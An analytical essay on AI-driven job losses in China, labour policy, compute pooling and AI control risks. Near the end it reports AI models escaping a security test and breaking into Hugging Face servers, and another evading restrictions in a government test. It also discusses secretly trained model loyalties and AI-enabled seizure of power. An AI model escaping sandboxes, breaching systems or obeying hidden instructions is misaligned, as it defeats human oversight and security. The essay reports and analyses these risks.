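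Attitudes to the technology seem fairly warm. *Workers in China worry over being replaced* (Chan and Fu, 2026) quotes Shujing He, an analyst at the research firm Plenum in Beijing, who sees "far less anti-AI sentiment" in China than elsewhere. Even people who have lost their jobs are often keen to start businesses that use AI. This is one analyst's impression, not an opinion poll, and people may be reluctant to criticise a technology that the government promotes. But the comparison is consistent with opinion in the United States, where most people oppose data centres near their homes.

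Some of the apparent enthusiasm for AI may also come from fear of losing work. Fei Zhaojun, a programmer in Beijing, lost his job along with about 160 colleagues two weeks after his boss asked him whether AI could soon replace human coders. He told Chan and Fu that "you just have to use it as everyone else is using it". Early in 2026 many Chinese people rushed to try OpenClaw, an AI agent. Poe Zhao, a writer whom Sheehan quotes, thinks this was closer to "grassroots career panic" than to enthusiasm. If so, anxiety about jobs may be speeding up the spread of AI, as workers teach themselves to use it before someone else replaces them.

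The Party can't safely conclude from this that it has little to fear, because people who dislike losing their jobs to AI have few safe ways to show it. Officials may learn how angry they are only when something provokes them, as the taxi company's letter did. In September 2020, a magazine article similarly provoked public outrage by describing how delivery apps pushed drivers to break traffic rules. Within a year the government had told the apps to allow more time for deliveries.

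### The layoffs around 2000

The strongest reason to doubt that AI layoffs would endanger the Party is that it has survived much worse. State-owned companies laid off 25 million workers between 1998 and 2001. Many of these workers had expected a job for life, and Sheehan notes that the north-east, where many of them lived, has still not really recovered. The Party stayed in power, and China's economy went on to grow very fast.

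Growth probably did most to limit the damage. Output per person rose about 25-fold between 1980 and 2020, so most people who lost one livelihood could find another, and their children usually did better. Sheehan thinks China's leaders were slow to worry about AI because this experience led them to expect that new jobs would again replace the old ones. A reader of his article adds that universities expanded quickly from 1999, which kept young people from competing with laid-off workers for jobs. That would be harder to repeat now that graduates are struggling to find work.

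The state also had more control over those layoffs because it owned the companies and could influence when and where they cut jobs. Private firms will make most of the decisions about replacing workers with AI, and competition may push many of them to do it at once.

A smaller, more recent case suggests what it might cost to keep people calm. Between 2016 and 2020 the central government set aside 100 billion yuan for about 1.3 million coal workers losing their jobs, or roughly 77,000 yuan each. In Wuhai, a mining city in Inner Mongolia, the money paid for early retirement and severance, local officials attracted chemical companies to replace the mines, and nobody reported any petitions. At the same rate, supporting 25 million people would cost about 1.9 trillion yuan, half of what the NDRC expects companies to invest in computing networks by 2030. Beijing could afford that over several years.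 But it expected local governments to contribute a similar amount for the coal workers, and many local governments now struggle to pay their staff. They would also have to find industries that want to hire people replaced by AI.

The layoffs around 2000 show that the Party can survive enormous job losses when the economy is growing fast enough to create other work. They offer less reassurance about a slow economy, where AI might take some of the new jobs too. Even if the Party's fear of unrest is exaggerated, it could hold AI back. In Wuhan, a letter and a few weeks of angry comments apparently stopped new robotaxis for months, though they never came close to threatening the government.

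## How has concern about jobs changed China's AI policy?

Since August 2025 the Chinese government has told officials to examine how AI affects jobs, and in October 2026 it told them to be careful about how fast AI spreads in industries that employ many people. It has placed few new duties on companies. Worries about jobs have held back a few visible services, such as Wuhan's robotaxis, but there is little evidence so far that these worries have slowed the spread of AI across the economy.

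### From one clause to a national plan

The policy began with a clause in the State Council's AI+ plan that told officials to "strengthen employment risk assessments", steer innovation towards fields that could create jobs, and soften the effect on employment. Sheehan at first expected nothing to come of the assessments, but a couple of months later a national standards group finished a technical standard that included guidance on carrying them out for generative AI. The guidance is very general, and companies don't have to follow it, but regulators may tighten it over time, as they did with the labelling of AI content.

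Officials also became blunter about the danger to jobs. In 2024 China's AI safety framework described AI as "transforming traditional views on employment". The September 2025 version predicted "a significant decline in demand for traditional labor". In November Gong Piming, a researcher at an institute under the NDRC, proposed in Study Times that the government keep employment stable by adjusting how far factories automate. Geopolitechs translated the article in *China will release policy document on responding to the impact of AI on employment*.

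In January 2026 the labour ministry promised a document on AI and jobs, according to Xinhua's *China to unveil policy to address AI's impact on jobs* (2026). The five-year plan of March 2026 included a brief instruction to "comprehensively address" the effect of AI and other new technologies on employment. The promised document took almost nine months to appear.

At that month's session of the legislature, a delegate and law-school dean named Ma called this kind of policy too weak. PolicyCN's *Two Sessions delegate proposes AI employment impact assessments* (2026) reports that Ma complained the government was concentrating on new occupations and doing too little to prevent job losses. Ma described offices where a senior expert with AI now does what used to take a senior expert and a junior assistant. But Shujing He, the Plenum analyst, said in Gulf Times' *China pins hopes on society-wide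 AI push to add jobs* that the leadership seemed to care more about adopting and improving AI than about dealing with job losses in advance.

The State Council went further in its employment plan for 2026–2030, published on 17 June. The plan's minimum aim is to avoid large-scale unemployment. Officials must assess how major policies and projects affect employment, and treat the number of jobs a project creates as an important factor in investment decisions. They are also to set up an early-warning system for the regions, industries and groups most at risk, and improve how they spot and handle risks to jobs from AI. Local governments that can afford it may create reserve funds.

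Bloomberg reported that the authorities want to look for signs of job losses from AI in industrial electricity use, social-insurance records and mobile payments. If a factory's electricity use stayed the same while it paid insurance for fewer people, for example, machines might be replacing its workers. The published plan mentions only better monitoring and data-sharing. The Next Web's *China's new five-year plan makes tracking AI's hit to jobs a national priority* notes that nothing the plan announces exists yet, and that the government dropped its usual five-year target for new urban jobs.

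In July four agencies, including the labour ministry and the NDRC, called for faster work on a system for assessing AI's effect on jobs, according to National Business Daily. The government was still developing that system nearly a year after the AI+ plan.

### What officials must do and what companies may do

The State Council's General Office published its guidelines on AI and employment on 23 October 2026. They contain 18 tasks in six areas. Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026) summarises these areas as creating jobs, making AI adoption friendlier to employment, teaching skills, improving job services, protecting workers, and monitoring risks.

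Many of the tasks promote AI. State investment funds are to back AI companies, and small firms are to get cheap, simple AI tools. The government encourages eastern provinces to develop the core of the industry and wants inland provinces to take on work such as labelling data and assembling devices.

Only a few of the tasks set for officials could slow the adoption of AI. Officials are to introduce AI first in dangerous jobs and where workers are scarce. In labour-intensive industries, they are to manage its scope, intensity and pace cautiously, so that it harms as few workers as possible. The table shows how much force the main measures have.

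| Measure | Who acts | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Put AI first into dangerous or hard-to-fill jobs | Officials | General instruction |
| Manage the pace of AI in labour-intensive industries | Officials | General instruction, with no limits and no industries named |
| Assess job risks when reviewing high-impact projects in fields with market-access rules | Officials | Required |
| Assess job risks of other AI projects | Officials | Depends on local conditions |
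| Add AI to emergency plans for mass unemployment | Officials | Required |
| Pay unemployment insurance on time and in full | Officials | Required for insured workers who qualify |
| Warn workers before introducing AI on a large scale, and help them change jobs | Companies | Encouraged |
| Try out a "buffer period" before workers become unemployed | Companies | Encouraged |

Even the required measures are instructions to ministries and provincial governments, not laws that a worker could enforce in court. The guidelines set no deadlines or penalties. Local officials who ignore them might get into trouble, but only if their superiors care more about jobs than about AI.

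The risk assessment probably has the most force, because it applies where a company already needs official permission. Robotaxi operators need permits, so a city worried about its taxi drivers would now have a formal reason to delay them. The assessment wouldn't cover an online shop that replaces its customer-service staff with a chatbot, because the shop doesn't need a permit. Officials can still approve a project after a bad assessment, but they have to arrange help for the workers who would lose their jobs.

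Beijing could have drawn on several proposals for stricter rules. Stephen G. describes two from the legislature's annual meetings in 2025. Liu Qingfeng, who runs the AI company iFlytek, suggested a grace period of 6 to 12 months before layoffs. Lü Guoquan, of the official trade union federation, pointed to foreign practices such as stopping companies from replacing more than 30% of the workers in one position, or charging them an extra tax of 0.5% to 3% to pay for unemployment benefits. The guidelines only suggest that companies explore a grace period, with no minimum length, and leave out the cap and the tax.

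They also don't specify how much money will go to retraining or to workers' pay during a buffer period. Local governments that already struggle to pay their own staff will find it hard to fund either.

### Can a company dismiss someone because AI can do the job?

Workers with employment contracts get firmer protection from a law that predates the current wave of AI. The Labour Contract Law lets an employer end a contract after "a material change in the objective circumstances" on which the two sides based it. A technology company in Beijing relied on this clause when it dismissed an employee named Liu, whose job it had automated.

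The arbitrator decided that AI didn't meet the test because adopting it was a business decision. The change must be unforeseeable and outside the company's control, as with a natural disaster or a new government policy. The company had to pay Liu 791,815 yuan (about $114,000). The Beijing authorities added that an employer in this position should first consider changing the contract, retraining the employee or offering another post.

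The Beijing decision was an arbitration award, though Scanlon and Gulf Times call it a court ruling. Beijing's labour bureau publicised it as a model case in December 2025. Chinese labour disputes normally go to arbitration before they reach a court. Courts have since taken the same view, including one in Hangzhou in 2026. At the end of April, Caixin Global reported that Chinese courts had ruled that companies cannot fire workers simply to replace them with AI. Because it came from a court, the Hangzhou decision carries more legal weight than the better-known Beijing award.

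A Beijing lawyer quoted by Stephen G. expects arbitrators in the city to refer to Liu's case and thinks it could influence other provinces, especially in the north. But an arbitrator in Guangdong doesn't have to follow it, so Scanlon goes too far in comparing a model case to *stare decisis*, the principle that American courts follow earlier decisions.

Companies can also avoid the problem by letting short contracts run out, hiring through agencies, or leaving posts empty when people resign. Many employees never bring a case, partly because they fear that a record of arbitration will put off future employers. Sheehan at first thought labour law would do little for Chinese workers, but a friend told him that employees often bring such cases and win.

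Officials also worried less about anger from employees like Liu than from people in flexible employment. The Next Web cites a projection that 320 million people, nearly half the workforce, will work this way in 2026. Many of them have no employment contract. A taxi driver who loses passengers to Baidu's robotaxis can't take the company to arbitration, so the driver's best hope is that officials withhold its permits.

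The rulings also cannot help graduates whom nobody has hired. They could even hurt these graduates, since a company that expects to automate a job in two years has less reason to fill it today if dismissal will be expensive. If Zhang Dandan is right that AI mainly reduces junior hiring, the law protects people who already have jobs, who are less at risk than graduates looking for work.

Sheehan guesses that the authorities see the rulings as a way to slow layoffs and gain time. He suggests that because Chinese manufacturers dominate their supply chains and face few serious foreign rivals, they may be able to keep workers they no longer need. But they have many Chinese rivals, and the price wars that Beijing complains about leave little money for unnecessary staff.

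### Slow down, retrain or redistribute

The leadership has three main ways to limit the harm to workers. It can slow the adoption of AI, train people for other work, or let AI replace them and share out the gains.

Slower adoption keeps people in jobs they already know how to do, and it costs the government little directly. But it gives up some of the growth that the leadership wants from AI, at a time when the government has just set its lowest growth target since the 1990s, 4.5% to 5%. Slower adoption also becomes harder to justify as the technology improves, because protecting each job then means losing more output.

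The government prefers training. It aims to subsidise more than 10 million training places in 2026, according to an article on Huanqiu. The Next Web's *China's state-run Workers' Daily calls for a 'dam' to protect labour rights* cites a Citigroup estimate that AI could displace 70 million Chinese workers. At 10 million places a year, training each of them once would take seven years, even if nobody else took a course. Training also helps only if there are jobs for the people who finish it, and officials can't be sure which skills will keep their value as AI spreads.

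Sheehan admires how well Chinese workers have adapted to past upheavals, but doubts that retraining will be enough this time. He notes that a commentary in People's Daily, the Party's newspaper, called education a "safety net" for workers but did not propose giving them any money.

Some local governments push state-owned companies to hire more people, and a few require at least half of the companies' new recruits to be recent graduates. This gets young people into work quickly, but the jobs don't always last. One user of Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, wrote that their company has to take on hundreds of graduates it doesn't need, and that most are gone after a year. Stephen G. cites a 2023 study that linked government subsidies to higher employment but found that the gains reversed a year later.

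Redistribution would protect people even if no new jobs appeared, but Xi dislikes the idea. In a 2021 speech he said that Latin American countries with generous benefits had produced "a group of lazy people with unearned incomes". He has also warned against the "idleness-breeding trap of welfarism". Part of his objection is practical. A government that promises more than it can afford will eventually disappoint people, which is dangerous for a party whose legitimacy depends on results. Sheehan thinks Xi also dislikes welfare for reasons beyond its cost.

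Cai Fang, probably China's best-known labour economist, argues the opposite in a 2025 paper on AI and employment. He says AI may destroy jobs sooner than it creates them, and may create fewer than it destroys. Since employing fewer people is only one way to raise productivity, he thinks the government should use law and policy to give developers aims other than cutting jobs. Scanlon reports that by February 2026 Cai expected AI to match or exceed human intelligence before long and to replace more and more human work. He wanted higher social spending and a study of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work.

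Cai also proposes to subsidise jobs in which productivity hardly rises, known as "Baumol jobs" after the economist William Baumol. A string quartet needs as many players as it did two centuries ago, but their pay has to keep up with pay elsewhere, so live music becomes relatively expensive. If AI makes most other things cheap, a country could afford to employ more musicians, carers and booksellers. The subsidies would spread money while giving people work, which might ease Xi's worry about idleness.

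A universal income would be much harder to reconcile with Xi's views or with China's budget. Even 100 yuan ($15) a month, which is too little to live on, would cost about 1.7 trillion yuan a year for 1.4 billion people. That is twice the average annual investment that the NDRC forecasts for computing networks. Supporting only displaced workers would cost far less, but officials would have to decide who had lost their jobs because of AI.

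In its October guidelines, the State Council mostly chose training, with some slowing of adoption and very little redistribution. It wants more gig workers in pension schemes and a larger trial of work-injury insurance. It also repeats a promise to use the "dividends" of AI to improve people's lives, but doesn't say who would pay or benefit. Four days after the guidelines came out, Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026) quoted Cai as saying the policies should be ready before the impact arrives. In the same article, a Tsinghua University scholar said displaced workers need a secure income while they look for new work. The debate about welfare is therefore open, even though Xi has made his view clear.

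### Does this make China worse at spreading AI?

Scanlon reasons that officials will hold AI back wherever job losses are easy to see, because the Party depends on stable employment and fears protests. She concludes that the political system may leave China "structurally less capable" of spreading AI disruptively than people tend to think. She doesn't say that China will spread AI more slowly than the United States, and she leaves open whether the tension between AI and stable employment will slow it at all.

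Her best evidence is the months-long freeze on new robotaxis after the dispute in Wuhan. She also reports that Meituan, China's largest food-delivery company, has limited its use of driverless delivery vehicles because the government wanted to protect the company's millions of couriers. She heard this from one unnamed person in the industry in November 2025, so it is weak evidence. But officials can slow a company down with a private phone call, so if Beijing does hold AI back in this way, researchers will find few documents to prove it.

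The official adoption figures give the opposite impression, though they are hard to interpret. In October 2026 Xinhua's *China to launch initiative to boost employment amid AI advances* (2026) put AI adoption in key industries at more than 80%. Xinhua's report on the guidelines, less than two weeks later, said that just over 30% of manufacturers with revenue above 20 million yuan had adopted AI by the end of 2025. The two figures cover different industries and dates, and they probably also define adoption differently. Xinhua doesn't say whether a company that bought one chatbot subscription counts as an adopter.

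The targets in the AI+ plan have the same weakness. The Chinese text sets the 70% and 90% goals for the use of "new-generation intelligent terminals, agents and other applications", where terminals are devices such as phones and computers. China could therefore reach 90% by putting AI assistants on most people's devices, with hardly any jobs lost.

Local governments don't seem to have become more cautious. In December 2025 Chongqing, a huge municipality in the south-west, set targets of 70% by 2026 and 80% by 2027, ahead of the national schedule. It kept a goal of more than 90% by 2030 in a new plan at the end of July 2026, six weeks after the State Council told officials to watch for job losses. On 21 October, two days before the State Council published its guidelines on employment, National Business Daily reported that the Party and State Council had called for AI+ to be fully carried out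 in all industries.

Chinese factories have also automated quickly despite the political risk of layoffs. The International Federation of Robotics counted 542,000 industrial robots installed worldwide in 2024, according to Geopolitechs, more than twice as many as ten years earlier. More than half of them went to China. This shows that a government worried about unemployment can still preside over very fast automation, at least while manufacturing is growing. The robots were installed before the new employment policies, so they aren't evidence of whether those policies work.

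China's ageing population gives it another reason to keep adopting AI. Gulf Times reports that about 300 million people will retire in the next decade, more than four times the number of workers Citigroup thinks AI could displace. Fewer workers will have to pay for more pensions, which will be easier if AI helps each of them produce more. On this view, China's leaders should worry more about slow adoption than about layoffs.

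The comparison is too simple, because young people will also be entering the workforce and the retirements won't always come in jobs that AI can do. An unemployed graphic designer, for example, probably couldn't replace a retiring builder. But a government that can choose where to introduce AI first could use retirements to reduce layoffs, and the October guidelines' preference for industries short of workers would help.

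Scanlon is therefore most likely to be right about services that need permits, operate in public and compete with large numbers of low-paid workers, such as robotaxis and delivery vehicles. Most of the AI+ plan concerns software used inside offices and factories, which meets none of these conditions. Companies there may find it expensive to dismiss people, but they can still adopt the technology.

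Adopting AI without layoffs could still reduce how much China benefits from it. A company that buys AI and keeps everyone in the same jobs may count towards the 90% target while producing little more than before. But employees who expect to keep their jobs have less reason to resist AI, and an employer who can't easily replace them has more reason to teach them to use it. To find out which effect is larger, researchers would need to compare how much output per worker rises after Chinese companies adopt AI with how much it rises at similar companies in countries where dismissal is easier.

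### The same worry in American politics

American employers can usually dismiss someone because AI does the work more cheaply, so the Beijing company would probably have won its case in the United States. Stephen G. notes that American anxiety about AI has focused on office workers, after layoffs at companies such as Amazon and Microsoft. In China, low-paid service workers may be at more risk, because robots already serve food in restaurants and carry orders to hotel rooms.

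American voters can elect legislators who will act on that anxiety. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, after a campaign in which candidates of both parties talked about AI and job losses. The law firm WilmerHale (2026), in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, expects AI to be at the top of the new Congress's agenda. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) says that AI probably did not decide many races, but that strong AI legislation is now much more likely. Any such law would need President Trump's signature, and Congress may regulate AI safety or children's use of AI before it addresses layoffs.

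For now, concern about jobs restrains companies more in China than in the United States, but the difference could shrink or reverse after January 2027. China can also restrain a technology, and reverse that decision, more quickly. Chinese officials needed no new law to freeze robotaxi permits or to lift the freeze months later. Congress usually takes much longer to act, and a limit on replacing workers with AI would be hard to repeal once voters relied on it.

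## Would much more powerful AI strengthen or weaken the case for an advantage?

Much more powerful AI would weaken the case for a Chinese advantage if it arrives in the next few years, because the country with the most compute would probably build it first. If it arrives in the 2030s, China may have enough of its own chips by then that its power plants matter more. China could catch up sooner by merging its AI companies into one national project, but the Party would have to trust somebody to run it.

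### A national project in "AI 2027"

The fullest account of such a project is fictional. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) imagines month by month how AI might overtake human ability. In the scenario, China has about 12% of the world's AI compute in mid-2026, and its best company, the invented "DeepCent", is six months behind the American leader. China's leader distrusts software companies but decides to nationalise AI research anyway. Companies start sharing what they know, and over the next year the best researchers join a collective led by DeepCent. More than 80% of new chips go to a guarded zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant, where the researchers will also live. By the end of 2027 the zone has 70% of China's compute. China still doesn't catch up, and its spies steal an American model.

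The scenario's numbers have proved more accurate than its political predictions. *Compute Forecast*, a paper on Europe's prospects, reports that Chinese models are six to nine months behind and cites a recent Epoch AI estimate that China has 11.5% of world compute, measured by power use. But there is no public sign of a merger. *从技术变革到全球治理* ("From technological change to global governance"; Zhou Li, 2026) describes Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu as separate companies that all let anyone download their leading models. China's largest AI data centres are also far smaller than America's largest.

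The closest real policy is the planned national computing network. Kendra Schaefer explains in the DigiChina forum that it is meant to pool compute by routing jobs between data centres. That helps companies that run finished models, but it doesn't put the chips or the researchers in one place.

A merger could still come late. In July 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues added a year and a half to their central forecast for when AI will outperform the best programmers, and China's leaders might respond later too.

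Observers disagree about whether Beijing wants to race for such AI at all. Johnson (2025) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is already central to its strategy, citing local governments' AGI pilots, which began in 2020, and Xi's call for the Politburo to win the advantage in AI. The Economist's *Xi Jinping and China’s plan to beat America in the AI race* takes the opposite view, quoting a vice premier's promise that China would not "blindly follow trends or engage in unrestrained international competition". Both could be right if Beijing wants AGI eventually but doesn't think the first country to get it wins everything.

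### What pooling would add

Suppose the United States has eight times as much compute as China. An American developer with an eighth of the American total would then have as much compute as a Chinese project that used every chip in China. The table shows the Chinese project's compute as a multiple of the leading American developer's.

| US leader's share of US compute | China pools everything | China pools two-thirds | China pools half |
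|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.50 | 1.67 | 1.25 |
| 12.5% | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 20% | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| 25% | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

The 20% row is probably closest to reality. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to *AI 2027*, projected that each of the two or three largest American developers would have 15–20% of the world's compute by the end of 2027. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, assumes that the United States has 87% of the world's compute in 2026. At that share, each of these developers would have 17–23% of American compute.

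China probably couldn't pool all of its compute. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* assumes it would pool about two-thirds. ChinaTalk's count of Chinese compute supports a similar figure, because more than a third of the total was rented abroad, and Washington would have strong reason to cut off a national project's access to foreign chips.

With two-thirds of China's compute, the project would have about 40% as much as the American leader. IFP expects China's top developer to have 10% as much as that leader in 2027, so pooling would give China's best team about four times the compute it would otherwise have. If leading labs quadruple their training compute every year, that is equivalent to a year of progress. The real gain would be smaller, since Chinese labs are already much closer to the frontier than one would expect from their compute alone.

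Pooling China's compute would help its best lab more than any other change Beijing could make by itself. But the United States could do the same. In one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, the US government combines the leading American projects. If both countries pooled all their compute, China would again have an eighth as much as the United States.

### What a merger would cost

A national project would have to take chips from other work. Dean assumes that the share of Chinese compute devoted to developing AGI would rise from 40% to 90%, leaving 10% for everything else. Alibaba and Tencent would have to turn away paying customers, and the government would struggle to meet its target of 90% AI adoption by 2030. A national project would therefore sacrifice diffusion to compete at the frontier, even though China's chances look better in diffusion.

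China would also lose some of the benefit of competition if its labs merged. They currently take different approaches, with 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) in Moonshot's Kimi K3 and 743 billion in Zhipu's GLM-5.3. If four teams each have an independent 30% chance of finding an important improvement in a given year, the chance that at least one succeeds is 76%. If they merged and backed a single approach, that approach would need a 76% chance of working to do as well.

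A sensible director could keep four teams inside the project and give the most chips to whichever did best. But a team that disagreed with the director could no longer raise money elsewhere to prove its point. A national planner in 2019 would hardly have picked DeepSeek's parent, a hedge fund, to found a leading AI lab.

Sharing knowledge would help less than one might expect, because Chinese labs publish their models and can already study each other's. The AI Futures Project thinks ideas also leak quickly between companies and countries, as researchers change jobs and read each other's papers. It adds that many researchers would quit if a government moved them to a secure base and banned their phones.

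### Sooner or later?

The AI Futures Project expects compute to matter even more once AI can do AI research. A lab could then run thousands of copies of its best model as researchers, but they would all need chips to test their ideas. The project estimates that a research workforce 1,000 times larger, all as good as the best human researchers, would make progress only 25 times faster. If that is right, China would lose most of the benefit that Cheng assumes it gets from having more engineers.

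Chinese labs are also working on AI that can improve itself. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). If self-improvement works soon, the American lead in chips could turn into a growing lead in models.

China would be better placed if much more powerful AI arrived later. The AI Futures Project thinks China could make large numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s if Washington keeps enforcing its export controls poorly, and that strict enforcement could delay this until the late 2030s. Epoch AI is less optimistic about Chinese chipmaking, so even the early 2030s may be too soon. Once China had the chips, its surplus of electricity would be very useful.

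This forecast depends on ideas continuing to leak. If American labs kept their best models and methods secret, Chinese labs could no longer learn from them and would fall further behind. If the methods leaked, a country with fewer chips could reach the same point some months later.

### Who would run it?

The director of a successful national AI project would have more power than Jack Ma's money and audience gave him, because the director would have a system that could break into computers, design weapons and advise on strategy better than any human staff. The summary of *AI 2027* warns that anyone with total control over superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at almost everything) could seize total power. In the scenario, a committee of American company leaders and government officials is in that position. The Party works hard to stop anyone in China from gaining so much power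 outside its control.

Beijing could divide the power in several ways, all of which would slow development somewhat. It could, for example, set up two rival projects so that neither director could act without fear of the other. Each project would have half the compute, which would put both about six months further behind if leading labs quadruple their compute every year.

Beijing could instead keep one project but split control of it. A state telecoms company might run the data centres, DeepSeek's researchers might train the model, and a Party office might decide who can use it. Nobody could then misuse the system alone, but the three would often disagree and have to wait for Beijing to decide. If ten disputes a year each stopped work for two weeks, the project would lose 20 weeks a year.

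A Party secretary could share authority with the project's director, as political officers do with commanders in the army, but the secretary might not understand the work well enough to notice a plot. Beijing could instead replace the director every couple of years, as it does with provincial leaders. That would probably be slower, because each new director would need months to learn the job.

Xi could take charge personally. That would be quick, and it would protect him from an ambitious director as long as he could trust the engineers. Other senior leaders might like it much less, because they would have no way left to restrain him.

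All these arrangements share a weakness. As Kokotajlo and colleagues explain, a company can train a model to follow written principles but cannot check whether the training worked. An engineer could secretly train the model to obey someone else, and neither a Party secretary nor Xi could be sure of finding out.

Leaving the companies separate is also risky for the Party, since one of them might build such a system alone. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* cites a July 2026 Reuters report that regulators were considering limits on overseas access to China's most advanced models, a sign that officials are already thinking about this risk. For now, several competing labs that all depend on the state for permits may suit the Party better than one very powerful lab, even if this makes it harder for China to catch up.

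### Rulers who no longer need workers or soldiers

Very advanced AI might also remove one of the main limits on the Party. The argument runs as follows:

1. A ruler needs workers to produce goods and pay taxes, and police and soldiers to enforce orders.
2. These people can strike, refuse an order or join a protest, so the ruler has to keep enough of them content.
3. Advanced AI and robots could do their work.
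4. A ruler with such machines could therefore ignore discontent that would be dangerous today.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) lists "power-concentrating mechanisms" among the great challenges that rapid AI progress would bring. *AI 2027*'s summary says that rulers with fully loyal AI would no longer have to heed the law, the public or even their former allies.

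China has already automated part of this work. The Ideas Letter describes a system in which the authorities divide neighbourhoods into small blocks and monitor them through cameras, police databases and residents' committees. It cites the political scientist Minxin Pei, who calls China a "sentinel state" that tries to stop threats before they form. AI could watch the camera footage and read messages, though people still have to make arrests.

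If the argument is right, job losses would eventually worry the Party less, and it would have less reason to hold AI back. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, a ruler never gains by blocking a technology that makes the ruler harder to replace. Leaders who expected this might even tolerate more unrest in the meantime.

But the way there could be very dangerous for them. Software can replace office workers before robots can replace riot police, so for some years the Party might face millions of angry, educated people while still relying on human officers, some of whom would have unemployed children. Soldiers who knew that machines would soon replace them would also have a reason to act against the Party while they still had weapons.

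The machines would also have to obey, and today's systems don't always. Zhong Yan (2026), in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"), describes how two OpenAI models escaped from a security test in July 2026. They were supposed to have no direct internet access, but they broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, apparently to look for material about the test. A month later, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the restrictions in a British government test, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

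Copies of one model also share its faults. In an army of a million soldiers, the rest can stop a hundred who are disloyal, but if a million robots run the same model, one hidden instruction or successful hack could turn them all against the ruler at once. The ruler would depend less on the loyalty of soldiers and much more on that of a few hundred engineers, which might make a coup easier.

AI that did most work could also make China rich enough to support everyone generously, and people might then have little reason to protest. Xi's dislike of welfare is an obstacle, but a future leader might not share it.

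Any of this would happen only after someone had built very powerful AI, so it can't help China build such AI first. The danger exists in the United States too, where a president with loyal machines could ignore voters, although courts, elections and rival politicians would give Americans more chances to prevent it.

### What Chinese officials say about losing control

Before most of these incidents, Chinese regulators had already taken up the idea of AI escaping human control. In September 2024, an AI safety framework issued under the CAC's guidance said that future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and seek power. The 2025 version added that AI's intelligence could make a sudden, unexpectedly large "leap".

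In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents. Under these, developers must get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. In July Xi told a conference in Shanghai that AI must "always remain under human control".

On 16 November, the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance"), in which Qing Yuan (2026) warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing Yuan adds that during an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, it might develop goals that people did not expect and even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan calls this the strongest language on the subject to appear in such an authoritative outlet, though some readers think it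 reflects the journal's own view and not a change in policy.

Qing Yuan wants "red lines", monitoring, emergency plans and international rules, but also room for industry to experiment. The essay doesn't propose slowing down. It also criticises unilateral export controls and small clubs of countries that shut out the developing world. Zhong Yan had written on *Qiushi*'s website in July that the answer to these risks was to speed up the governance of AI, and certainly not to refuse to develop it.

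The government has made similar promises. On 3 November the NDRC said China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, as ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026). After Xi met President Trump in Shenzhen later that month, China called in its account of the meeting for the two countries to keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails", but neither side has explained what these would be.

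### Would fear slow China down?

So far, fear of losing control has led to closer supervision but no slowdown. The 2026 guidelines call for agents that people can stop, but don't limit how capable the agents may be. When Anthropic called for slower development, the state newspaper Global Times attacked the idea as a "Cold War" tactic.

However, the Party has an unusually strong reason to take the danger seriously. It tries to prevent independent centers of power, and an AI system that nobody controlled would be one that it might not be able to stop with arrests, as it can with billionaires. Chinese officials can also halt a project without waiting for a court or a new law, so if they were convinced that a model was about to escape, they could probably shut it down sooner than American officials could.

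China's leaders might be slower to learn that an AI system is dangerous. A lab manager who reports a frightening test result risks losing the project and taking the blame, and an employee who tells the public risks much worse. Supervisors placed inside the lab would have similar worries if Beijing had promised to catch up with the United States. American employees can warn journalists and legislators, although companies may ignore the warnings.

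Chinese leaders may also not yet believe in the most extreme version of the risk. In jacquesthibs's impression, Chinese companies are starting to take AGI seriously, but not superintelligence. Some Chinese scientists do take superintelligence seriously. In an interview published by China Daily, *Superintelligence development* (2026), Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences argued that safety should come first, because people might not understand a superintelligence well enough to control it. The interviewer was a People's Daily commentator, so the subject is at least open for discussion.

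China's promised AI law will be an early test of whether the state can control dangerous models without slowing its labs. The 2023 rules on chatbots exempt models that a company hasn't released to the public, but a dangerous model could escape while its developer was still testing it. The new law would slow the leading labs if it required approval for large training runs, but only slightly if it just required them to report their tests and admit inspectors.

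Beijing has little reason to slow down alone, since it is already behind. A joint slowdown with the United States would be more attractive because it would give Chinese chipmakers time to improve. American negotiators will probably notice this and may ask for limits on chip production in return.
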